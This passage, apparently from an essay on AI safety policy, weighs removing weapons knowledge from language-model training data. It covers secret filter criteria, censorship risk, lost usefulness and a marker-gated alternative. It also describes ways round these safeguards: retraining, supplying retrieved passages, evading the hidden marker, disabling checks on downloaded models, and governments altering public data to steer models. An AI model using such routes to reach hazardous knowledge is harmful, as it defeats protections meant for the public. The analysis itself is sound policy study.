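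Secret criteria are harder to defend because outsiders cannot tell whether they are careful or arbitrary. Outsiders cannot read the list behind the nuclear classifier or the cyber threshold that the National Security Agency sets. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods used to remove weapons knowledge from training data can also remove historical events or political viewpoints. A government could even influence models without their developers' knowledge by changing public data.

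A developer can answer part of this by publishing the levels, the reasons for them and the amount of text removed at each, while keeping the items themselves private. An outside reviewer with access to the removed text could check that it matches the published reasons. This would restrain an honest company, but not a government that wants to censor.

Filtering also makes a model somewhat less useful, and tests may not show by how much. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8 per cent of documents, many of them presumably harmless, since it searched only for words. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on general tests, but such tests contain few questions that a vaccine researcher would ask. Word-by-word filtering and removable modules reduce the loss. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes removing nothing. Its model uses hazardous knowledge only when the company's server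 adds a hidden marker that users cannot type. This preserves the most usefulness but gives the least protection, because anyone who gets around the marker can reach the knowledge.

The most damaging objection to limiting what a model knows may be that it can look up the missing information through web search. O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 questions and supplied passages containing the answers, and the models did well. They did much worse with an additional safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

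O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search the web doesn't need the model to find the passage. That is true of a fact on a single page but less convincing for Ansley, where the figures might be spread across four public documents and the user has to know which four to read and what to do with them. The developer of a hosted assistant can restrict what its search tool opens and check the finished answer before the user sees it, but someone who downloads a model can connect it to any search tool and switch off the checks.
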